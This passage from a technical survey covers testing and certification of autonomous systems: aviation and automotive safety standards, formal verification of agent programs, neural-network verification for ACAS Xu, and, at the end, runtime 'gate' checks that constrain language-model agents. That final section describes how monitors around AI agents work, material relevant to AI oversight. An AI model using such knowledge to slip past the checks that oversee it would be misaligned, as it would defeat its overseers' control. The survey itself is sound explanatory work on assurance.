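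### Scenario-based testing of vehicles and robots

Developers of autonomous vehicles also need far more tests than they can run physically. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) calls exhaustive real-world testing costly, impractical and dangerous, and scenario-based simulation a key alternative. Testers can describe a scenario at four levels of detail. A functional scenario might be "a car cuts in on a motorway", and an abstract scenario states the same events formally. A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a gap of 5 to 30 metres, and a concrete one fixes every value so that the simulator can run it. BERT2's tests similarly began as sequences of actions and were then given exact positions and times.

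*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar, 2026) links scenarios to hazards that engineers have already identified. The simulations measure quantities such as time to collision and minimum distance, which can reveal a near miss that a pass/fail assertion would not show.

Deciding when a set of scenarios is complete enough remains difficult. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists scenario, situation and requirements coverage as possible criteria. But *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a review of existing methods for choosing test values found they lacked a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

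Some simulators generate the surroundings as the car drives, so the same starting scenario can unfold differently depending on what the car does. *WM-Cov* (2026) therefore assesses coverage after the simulator has generated the interaction and before the test counts as evidence.

Robot developers combine simulation with other evidence in similar ways. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that must fly back and land by itself if it loses its signal. Its developers used hazard analysis, laboratory experiments and a simulator that includes people as obstacles. For a fire-fighting drone, another team generates tests from a digital model and checks whether the drone behaves as the model predicts. Farrell and colleagues list as an open problem how to extend the corroborative method beyond narrowly defined tasks such as BERT2's handover.

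## Certifying autonomy under standards written for conventional software

The researchers who tested BERT2 set their own targets for successful handovers. For an aircraft, a regulator decides whether the developer's evidence shows that the system meets the rules for its use, a decision called certification. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) stresses that certification is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. Regulators usually rely on standards, in which panels of experts describe how to demonstrate compliance.

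DO-178C, published by the US standards organisation RTCA, is one of the most demanding software standards. Following it is the main way to get software approved for use on civil aircraft. The standard assumes that engineers can write down in advance what the software should do.

### From a rule to a tested program

Engineers assign each piece of software to one of five levels, according to the worst effect its failure could have.

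| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit on such failures per flight hour | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Every statement and decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | None | No requirement |

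The failure limits come from airworthiness rules for an aircraft's systems. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) summarises these rules. At higher levels, DO-178C sets more objectives, with 71 at Level A and 26 at Level D, and requires independent people to do more of the checking. It does not convert the limits into a failure rate for software.

The rule against taxiing without permission shows how the process works. Webster and colleagues verified this property for VEC123, their virtual unmanned aircraft:

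□ (B taxying → B taxi_clearance_given)

Under DO-178C, a developer would take the rule through these steps:

1. The system requirement is that the aircraft does not taxi without clearance.
2. A high-level software requirement makes the agent responsible for part of this. The agent must not start the taxi phase unless it has a current clearance.
3. Low-level requirements give enough detail to write the code, such as which message counts as a clearance and when it expires.
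4. A programmer writes the plan, with the clearance as a condition in its guard.
5. Testers derive tests from the requirements, with and without a clearance, and run them on the finished program.

The developer records which requirement each piece of code implements and which tests check it. Engineers then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code these tests exercised. A gap may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the unexercised code should not be there.

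Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the aircraft may taxi only when it has a clearance, its route is ready and no vehicle is in the way, this takes four tests, compared with eight to try every combination. One test satisfies all three conditions, and each of the others breaks a different one.

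This measure can miss a fault in an agent program, such as the wrong order of plans in the path-following robot. The three tests that missed that fault run both plans and make each guard both true and false. They therefore achieve full coverage even by the Level A measure, although none puts an obstacle on the path.

Coverage of the interpreter is even less informative. The interpreter treats plans as data and selects all of them with the same code, so tests of a few plans could cover all of that code and still leave many other plans untested. A developer would have to measure coverage of the plans themselves.

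### When a proof can replace a test

RTCA's guidance on using proof is DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) describes the draft as guidance on using formal methods "for credit" in certification, with results at least as good as those of the conventional approach.

A developer who wants this credit must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning. The method must also be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must justify every assumption as well. If a model assumed that aircraft turn instantly, as the first one in the 500-foot experiment did, the developer would need evidence that this simplification was safe.

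A proof can replace tests of the low-level requirements, but the developer must then achieve the aims of structural coverage another way, which includes showing that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. The 23 properties of VEC123 were not a complete specification, so a plan they did not cover could do harm without violating any of them. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware that runs it.

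*DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) presents three examples of using different kinds of formal methods to meet DO-178C objectives. The examples come from a study that NASA commissioned from Boeing and Rockwell Collins because, according to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, developers would probably need more guidance than DO-333 provides.

### Requirements that a pilot used to meet

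The chain for the taxi rule starts with a written requirement, but much of what pilots do is unwritten. Patchett and colleagues explain that safety engineers look for functions that a system fails to perform, performs incorrectly or performs at the wrong time. In a conventional aircraft, this analysis does not formally include the pilot, and nobody certifies the pilot's decisions the way they certify software. When an agent takes over those decisions, its developer has no list of requirements to start from.

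Fisher and colleagues give the example of an aircraft losing a wing. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that both wings are attached, because any pilot would notice if one were not. An autonomous system might detect only that the aircraft had become unstable and choose a manoeuvre that needs two wings. They also cite a real flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

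The taxi property has a similar gap. A pilot with clearance would still stop for a fuel truck, but an agent that drove into the truck would satisfy the formula. An agent that never taxied would satisfy it too. Fisher and colleagues warn about this second problem in air traffic control, where a system could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They suggest that regulators also specify how much traffic the system must handle.

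### Qualifying the model checker

A developer who relies on AJPF's result also has to show that AJPF is reliable enough for the purpose. This is called tool qualification, and another RTCA document, DO-330, explains how to do it. The requirements depend on the harm a faulty tool could cause. A model checker usually needs less evidence than a code generator, because it could only fail to detect an error in the aircraft's software, while a code generator could introduce one. The model checker needs more evidence if the developer uses its results to justify skipping other checks.

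The Gwendolen interpreter would run on the aircraft, so it is not a tool in this sense. Both the interpreter and the Java virtual machine beneath it would have to meet DO-178C at the level required for the decisions the interpreter carries out. This could be a much larger task than qualifying AJPF. Translating the agent program into a simpler language before flight would avoid this work, but the developer would then have to verify the translation.

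NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* describes a NASA study from 2014 to 2016, encouraged by the US Federal Aviation Administration, of whether developers could qualify formal tools at all. Kestrel Technology simulated qualifying a static analysis tool and Java PathFinder, on which AJPF is built. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* explains that Rockwell Collins did the same for another model checker, Kind 2. These exercises produced examples of the necessary documents, but no regulator qualified the tools for a real aircraft. Qualifying AJPF would also require evidence about the parts its developers added to Java PathFinder, including the component that checks temporal properties.

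### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

Conventional certification usually assumes that engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand and that this set will not change. Fisher, Collins and colleagues argue in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that a complex autonomous system may violate both assumptions because the machine and its surroundings change after approval. They propose that the system carry a model of its own components and a model of the safety limits from its certification. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, for example, the agent could recognise the fault and stop relying on that sensor. The system would detect that it was leaving the conditions under which a regulator had approved it, but it would not recertify itself. It could also miss a change that neither model represented.

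Another proposal is to approve a system gradually. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, compare this with the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs for limited uses before wider ones. The certificate would list permitted combinations of use and context, and regulators could revise the list as evidence accumulated. In their example, a delivery drone that loses its radio connection must land wherever it is, possibly on a delivery robot. Connections fail more often among city buildings, so regulators might permit the drone in a suburb first. Testing would move from the laboratory to supervised trials and then to monitored use, and could return to an earlier stage if problems appeared.

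This suits hazards that designers can discover only in use. But some evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to risk, and a few years without an accident in a suburb would provide little information about a failure that should occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

### Standards for other industries

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, uses four safety integrity levels. Fisher and colleagues point out that it recommends formal methods at all but the lowest. The standard's 2010 edition marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4. A developer who uses it anyway must justify the choice and get an assessor's agreement. The entry covers only fault correction, but an assessor could plausibly apply it to an agent that switches a satellite's fuel lines after a rupture.

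ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, assigns each hazard a level from A to D (the strictest) according to how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid harm. For a life-threatening hazard in a common situation, the level is B if almost any driver could avoid the harm and D if hardly anyone could. Removing the driver can therefore raise the requirements for the same software.

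ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, but a car can also cause harm when every part works as designed, for example if its camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448 covers these limitations, along with foreseeable misuse. Developers look for dangerous scenarios, reduce the risk from those they know about, and gather evidence that few unknown ones remain. For a car with a verified agent, much of this work would concern how sensor readings become beliefs, which AJPF does not check.

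UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, was written with fully driverless vehicles in mind. It requires the developer to present a structured safety argument covering a long list of topics, and to keep checking that argument against experience after the vehicle enters service. It does not require any particular technology or set a pass mark for road tests. An AJPF result could support the safety argument, but UL 4600 does not specify how much weight to give it.

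### An assurance case for taxiing

This kind of argument is called an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. It sets out why a system is acceptable for its intended use and links each claim to evidence. Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams, and Fisher and colleagues mention more than 20 tools for creating them.

A small case for VEC123 might start with the claim that the aircraft never taxis without permission. The argument is that the aircraft taxis only when the agent believes it is taxiing, that the agent then believes it has clearance, and that this belief is correct. Each step needs its own support:

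| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft taxis only when the agent believes it is taxiing | Tests of the flight control system | The tests cover faults that could move the aircraft |
| If the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance | AJPF's verification of the property | AJPF, the interpreter and the environment model are adequate |
| If the agent believes it has clearance, a controller has cleared this aircraft for this route | Tests of the radio link and message software | No clearance is misheard, out of date or meant for another aircraft |

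The last step is the weakest. If the agent received a clearance in the morning, completed a flight and never deleted the belief, it could taxi that afternoon without permission and still satisfy the verified formula. The concern is realistic because an early version of the same program kept an old fuel reading after landing. A further property could require the agent to delete the clearance at the end of each flight or when a controller withdraws it.

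A message meant for another aircraft is harder to exclude. Suppose, with invented figures, that the radio software produces a false clearance once in 100,000 flights, and that each flight lasts an hour. If the resulting failure counts as hazardous, its rate is 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Greater confidence in AJPF would not change that rate. The aircraft could reduce it by repeating each clearance to the controller, as pilots do. If this caught 99.9 per cent of the false clearances, the rate would fall to 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, provided that the cause of the original error did not also affect the repetition.

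Writing out an assurance case shows where more evidence would be useful. But it can't reveal a step that the people who wrote it never considered, so someone else needs to look for reasons the claim might be false.

### Licensing an agent like a pilot

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and choosing suitable evidence for each:

| Layer | What it does | Example in aviation | Possible evidence |
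|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Controls movement through rapid feedback | Autopilot | Simulation, testing and proofs about continuous motion |
| Rules | Follows explicit rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air | Model checking and proof |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules do not fit | Airmanship | Verification of explicit priorities, and test scenarios |

They suggest finding the requirements by starting with what a human needs to do the same job. A pilot's licence covers physical skill, knowledge of aircraft and knowledge of the rules. Simulation could assess an agent's handling of the aircraft. A written examination would be useless because software can store every answer without being able to apply it, so examiners would use realistic scenarios or formal proofs. Examiners would also have to check for qualities they take for granted in people, such as common sense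 and a wish to survive. They could leave out anything the agent's job does not require, such as landing for an agent that flies only at cruising altitude.

The comparison gives regulators a familiar place to start and helps them find requirements that nobody has written down. Patchett and colleagues add that an agent has one advantage over a human pilot, because engineers can verify the actual software that will make the decisions. Highly trained test pilots may make different decisions from the airline pilots who later fly the aircraft. The researchers propose checking the software first, then running it through many simulated flights. They doubt that simulated evidence alone will ever be enough for certification, but expect it to show where real flight tests should concentrate.

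The main objection is that a licence examination tests only a sample of situations. Examiners can infer a great deal from a short test because human candidates share a background of experience and common sense. A program that passes the same scenarios may fail in a slightly different one. Formal verification can cover more cases, but it checks only stated requirements, and the reason for considering a licence is that some requirements are unstated.

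A pilot's licence also covers one person, while the same agent might fly thousands of aircraft. Every copy of the agent can respond to a rare situation in the same wrong way, whereas two pilots seldom make the same mistake at once. A regulator might therefore reasonably require more evidence for an agent than for a pilot. A pilot's licence also does not state a probability of error that could be compared with the limits for aircraft systems.

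The principles layer creates a further difficulty because it can override the rules. If fire broke out beside a parked aircraft, its pilot might taxi away without waiting for clearance. Allowing the agent to do the same changes the verified property to

□ (B taxying → (B taxi_clearance_given ∨ B emergency))

An agent that too readily believed there was an emergency could now taxi at any time without violating the formula. Someone also has to decide which exceptions are acceptable. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, did not allow a driver to exceed the speed limit even to save a life. They regard agreeing on such principles as an unsolved problem for regulators, and think it is hopeless to try to translate existing standards into formal requirements automatically with current methods.

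### The position in December 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for AI in aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that act under human oversight (Level 2) and systems that operate with little or no human intervention (Level 3). VEC123's agent, which manages a whole flight, would probably be Level 3.

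EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover only Levels 1 and 2, so VEC123's agent would probably fall outside them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

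EASA's guidance comes closer to covering such an agent. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its latest concept paper, which extends the guidance to symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is a step towards future rules and does not yet give developers an approved route to certification.

EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. An AI system that writes proofs for Isabelle could meet this condition because Isabelle checks every step. The developer would still have to justify relying on Isabelle.

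EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International have not finished their joint standard for machine learning (EUROCAE ED-324, SAE ARP6983) either. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. The standard concerns machine learning, so an agent program would still rely mainly on DO-178C and DO-333.

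Outside aviation, IEEE 7009 (2024) describes methods for designing autonomous systems that fail safely. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An agent that stops a robot near an obstacle has a safety function, but this requirement would not apply to it if its behaviour is fixed.

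The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For aircraft, the requirements take effect through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own rules.

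It is less clear whether the Act covers agent programs. Its introductory text includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge but excludes those that only execute rules written by people. A BDI program has features of both, since people write its plans and it chooses among them by reasoning from its beliefs.

No regulator is known to have accepted a proof about an agent program as certification evidence. Farrell and colleagues compare the evidence for 11 autonomous systems, including the Care-O-bot and the nuclear inspection robot, and record no such acceptance. They list demonstrating acceptable assurance for the nuclear robot as an open problem. Webster and colleagues produced their results for VEC123 as potential certification evidence, but there was no real aircraft to certify.

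## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance: why learned policies are harder

People wrote the plans for every agent program described so far. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing for large aircraft, instead bases its decisions on a table of numbers that a computer calculated. For the unmanned version, ACAS Xu, researchers trained neural networks to replace the table. Attempts to verify the table and the networks show how verification changes when nobody has written the decisions as rules.

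### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X advises pilots how to adjust vertical speed when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its advisories include "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The message "clear of conflict" means the pilot need do nothing. The system is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

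The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process in which a near collision carries a large penalty. Each advisory also carries a small penalty, because pilots would not accept a system that constantly interrupted them. The designers then used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score every advisory in a very large number of sample situations. In flight, ACAS X estimates the scores for the current situation from the nearest samples and, with some additional rules, picks the advisory with the highest score.

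This advice is optimal only under the designers' model and penalties. The penalties trade some safety for fewer interruptions, so a separate argument is needed to show when the advice is safe.

### Proving when an advisory is safe

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) provides that argument using KeYmaera X, a successor to the theorem prover in the cruise-control study. The table has more than 29 million regions between its sample points, too many to include in a proof, so Jeannin and colleagues left it out and determined, for each advisory, the situations in which following it prevents a near collision.

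For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the worst case is the weakest response the advisory permits, which is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of g and then climb at exactly 1,500. Suppose the intruder is r feet ahead and h feet higher, and the horizontal gap closes at r_v feet per second. Let z(t) be the height the aircraft gains relative to the intruder in t seconds. The advisory is safe if, at every time t from 0 onwards,

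|r − r_v t| > 500 or z(t) > h + 100

Whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the one with ACAS X must be more than 100 feet above the intruder. A stronger climb only increases this margin.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the resulting theorem, which is that no near collision ever occurs if an encounter starts in a situation that passes the test and the system switches only to advisories that pass it. The theorem assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the pilot responds as the advisory requires. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats encounters as games, in which a proof has to include a response to anything the other player does.

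The condition "at every time t" works well in a proof but is slow to evaluate, so Jeannin and colleagues derived inequalities without t and proved them equivalent to the original condition.

### Comparing the proof with the table

They used these inequalities to check the table's advice in all 648 billion of its sample situations, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a counterexample whenever the advice failed the test and a different advisory would have passed.

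In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, closing at 200 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute while the intruder descends at 1,500. If neither changes course, they reach the same altitude while still about 1,900 feet apart and pass with 560 feet of vertical separation. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once, and receives no further advice, passes within about 30 feet of the intruder's altitude. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulation and was correcting it.

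About 15 billion of the roughly 196 billion situations with no earlier advisory in force were counterexamples. Many were harmless because ACAS X could still strengthen or reverse its advice. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second test that allows for one later correction. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and strongly the pilot was assumed to react. These figures do not measure the risk in flight, since some situations are much rarer than others and both tests reject some safe advice.

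Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it does not cover the estimated scores between sample points.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs and descents, so the ACAS X theorem does not cover it. Its lookup table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, which need less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong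 turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Developers previously tested collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that tests cannot rule out bad advisories for inputs that fall between the tested ones.

### How each unit splits the problem

A network consists of layers of units. In these networks, each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

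Katz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input, two ReLU units and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and y must stay below 1.5. Each unit is either on and passes its value through, or off and outputs 0.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs in this case | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
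| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

The requirement holds in all four cases. In each case the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But each added unit doubles the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Calculating bounds avoids most of these cases. In the example, each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That bound doesn't rule out 1.5, but splitting on the first unit does, with only two cases to check. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0. Either way, y is at most 1.

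Katz and colleagues say this network's output always equals its input, but their printed equations give the input's absolute value. This doesn't affect their check, which uses only inputs from 0 to 1.

Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. It starts with values that may break the ReLU rule, repairs them one unit at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is easy because it only requires running the network, but no known polynomial-time method can determine whether a violation exists for any given network.

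### What the 2017 study found

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Holds for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 h |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 h |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Holds | 7.8 h |
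| The same (second version) | 42 | Holds | 3.5 h |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 h |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 h |

Three further requirements, each for a single network, held after between 5.5 and 50 hours.

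The last failure in the table was an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They made no correction for the 35 failures of the second requirement. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the developers judged this acceptable, so the requirement was stricter than they wanted.

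A network could satisfy the first requirement and still advise a turn, because a score below the fixed limit need not be the lowest of the five. None of the ten requirements is that the aircraft avoid each other. To address this, Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with the safe regions for ACAS X.

Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

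### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets. The best tools use graphics processors to calculate bounds and split cases when the bounds are too loose, as in the two-unit example.

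The ACAS Xu problems are still in use. There are now 186, each with a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas some of the original checks took days or never finished. Across the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 requirements and found violations of 1,182 others. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

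The largest networks are now about 10,000 times the size of one ACAS Xu network, but size alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can prove:

| Network | Parameters | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | Does the aircraft stay stable throughout a region? |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Do the safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds? |
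| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice right across a range of encounters? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label survive tiny changes to a given image? |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive changes to between one and all of a given image's pixels? |

The transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, another common design for images.

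Verifiers make mistakes too. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 1 for α,β-CROWN and 955 for an early version of Agate. Some problem sets have answers known in advance to expose such errors. One longer-term goal listed by Ladner and colleagues is for tools to produce a proof whenever they report that a requirement holds. A separate program could then check the proof, as Isabelle does.

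### Properties without beliefs or plans

The cruise-control agent's main property was that it accelerates only if it believes it is safe to do so. A neural network stores no explicit belief about safety, so a requirement can refer only to the network's inputs and outputs.

This is a small loss for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and a requirement about distance is closer to what matters than one about belief. The results still depend on accurate sensors, as they do for agent programs.

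The difference is greater when a check fails. AJPF's counterexample about VEC123's fuel belief led to one missing instruction in one plan. Reluplex's counterexample identified an input for which the network gave the wrong advice, but the error can't be attributed to any single one of the network's 13,000 parameters.

Case splits are also less informative than branches in a program. A programmer who writes the condition "there is an obstacle" knows which other conditions can accompany it. A ReLU unit turning on usually has no such meaning, so a person has little basis for leaving out cases. But this doesn't necessarily make verification slower. For each requirement, Reluplex nested its splits at most about 70 deep on average, far below the 300 units. The time limits for all 186 ACAS Xu problems now add up to six hours, while AJPF took around 12 hours to check the agent of one vehicle in a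 platoon.

### Perception without a specification

Requirements are much harder to write when the input is an image. There is no agreed formula for "this image contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, and having one would make the network unnecessary.

The usual substitute is robustness, which requires that small changes to a correctly labelled image do not change the label. Robustness does not guarantee that a new image of a different pedestrian will be labelled correctly. The changes can also be extremely small, such as camera movements of up to a hundredth of a millimetre in one set of competition problems.

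Some researchers describe camera images indirectly, using a second network to generate them. In one set of verification problems, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The second network generates its input images from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, so a requirement can refer to position and heading instead of pixels. The verification result covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include any with an object on the taxiway.

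Explicit programs do not avoid this difficulty, because the software that supplies a BDI agent with the belief "pedestrian" is often a neural network.

### From one decision to a whole flight

Each Reluplex result covers a single piece of advice. ACAS Xu updates its advice as the encounter develops, and a series of individually reasonable turns could still lead to a collision. AJPF, by contrast, checks an agent's behaviour over sequences of decisions.

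A proof is also harder when it must cover a larger range of inputs. Katz and colleagues tested whether the advice stays the same when each of the five inputs changes by up to a given amount, measured on the network's own scale. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and four hours for 0.1.

Closed-loop verification includes the motion that results from each decision. One approach trains a second network, a safety certificate, which marks out a set of states. A verifier then checks two conditions:

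1. Every state in the set is safe.
2. From every state in the set, the policy's action leads to another state in the set.

If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely. Staying in the set is an invariant, as in the blocks-world proof, but here it comes from training. The quadrotor problems use a Lyapunov function, which is trained together with the controller. Its value must keep falling as the aircraft settles, like the score for misplaced blocks.

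These proofs show that results about networks can extend beyond small regions and single decisions, but so far they cover only small systems. The certificates handle two to six state variables, and the quadrotor controller has 275 parameters. The proofs also rely on a model of the system's motion. In the quadrotor problems, that model is another small network trained to approximate the equations of flight, so the result applies to the real aircraft only as far as the approximation is accurate.

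Farrell and colleagues describe a larger system, an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable using sonar. Its developers verified both the networks that label the sonar data and some aspects of the closed loop. They covered the rest with simulation, runtime monitoring and a structured safety argument, partly because ocean currents make the vehicle's motion hard to predict.

### After retraining

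A proof about a network applies to only one set of weights. Retraining the network to correct the "weak left" failure could change any of those weights, and therefore the network's advice in situations that the verifier had already checked.

Changing an agent program also invalidates its verification, but a programmer who edits one plan leaves the others unchanged and can often see which properties depend on that plan. After a network is retrained, every property must be checked again. The verifier works automatically, so this takes mainly computer time rather than human effort, and it is practical for a network as small as ACAS Xu.

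The safe regions for ACAS X do not depend on the table, so Jeannin and colleagues can reuse the proof for every new version and have to repeat only the comparison.

### Shields and decision trees

A system can also enforce a condition that is independent of the policy while it runs. A shield checks each action a policy chooses and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. They compute the shield from a temporal-logic requirement and a simplified model of the environment, so nobody has to verify the policy. A shield may correct one action and then let the policy continue, whereas Simplex hands control to a second controller.

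For ACAS X, no available advisory passed the test in 10 to 14 billion of the sample situations, depending on the assumptions. A shield based on that test would have no action it could guarantee in those situations. It would have to intervene earlier to keep the aircraft out of them, which would produce more alerts. The ACAS X designers built this trade-off into their penalties.

Another remedy is to replace the network with something easier to check. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a network, concentrating on the situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests on the inputs, which makes it much closer than a network to the guards of an agent program. They used VIPER to produce a tree that provably never loses a simple version of the video game Pong.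 The proof applies to the tree, so the tree has to control the system in place of the network. This works best when a few meaningful inputs determine the right action, because a tree that tested individual pixels would be no easier to understand than the network.

In the taxiing problems, a set of linear formulas approximates the network, and the verifier has to show that the network stays within a stated distance of them. If it does, a result about the formulas that allows for this distance also holds for the network.

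### Checks around language-model agents

Large language models now also act as agents, deciding which software tools to use and when a task is finished. These models are far larger than the networks in the competition, and few of their tasks have a precise specification. Some researchers therefore put conventional checks around the models.

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) propose a design in which ordinary code decides whether an agent may proceed. The code runs fixed checks, called gates, such as whether an answer appears anywhere in the text the agent retrieved. A second language model can judge questions that no gate can settle. An agent that fails too often must stop and report which check it failed. Afoud and Wu claim no formal guarantees about the answers because each check, like a runtime monitor's, concerns one output of one run. The limit on attempts does guarantee that every run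 ends.

Part of the design was tested with an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that require four linked searches. Without the checks, the agent answered none of ten questions and kept going until it hit a limit on steps or text. With the checks and no separate planning stage, it answered eight of ten and declined to answer the other two. Gates made eight of the nine corrections in the study. Adding a planning stage made the results worse.

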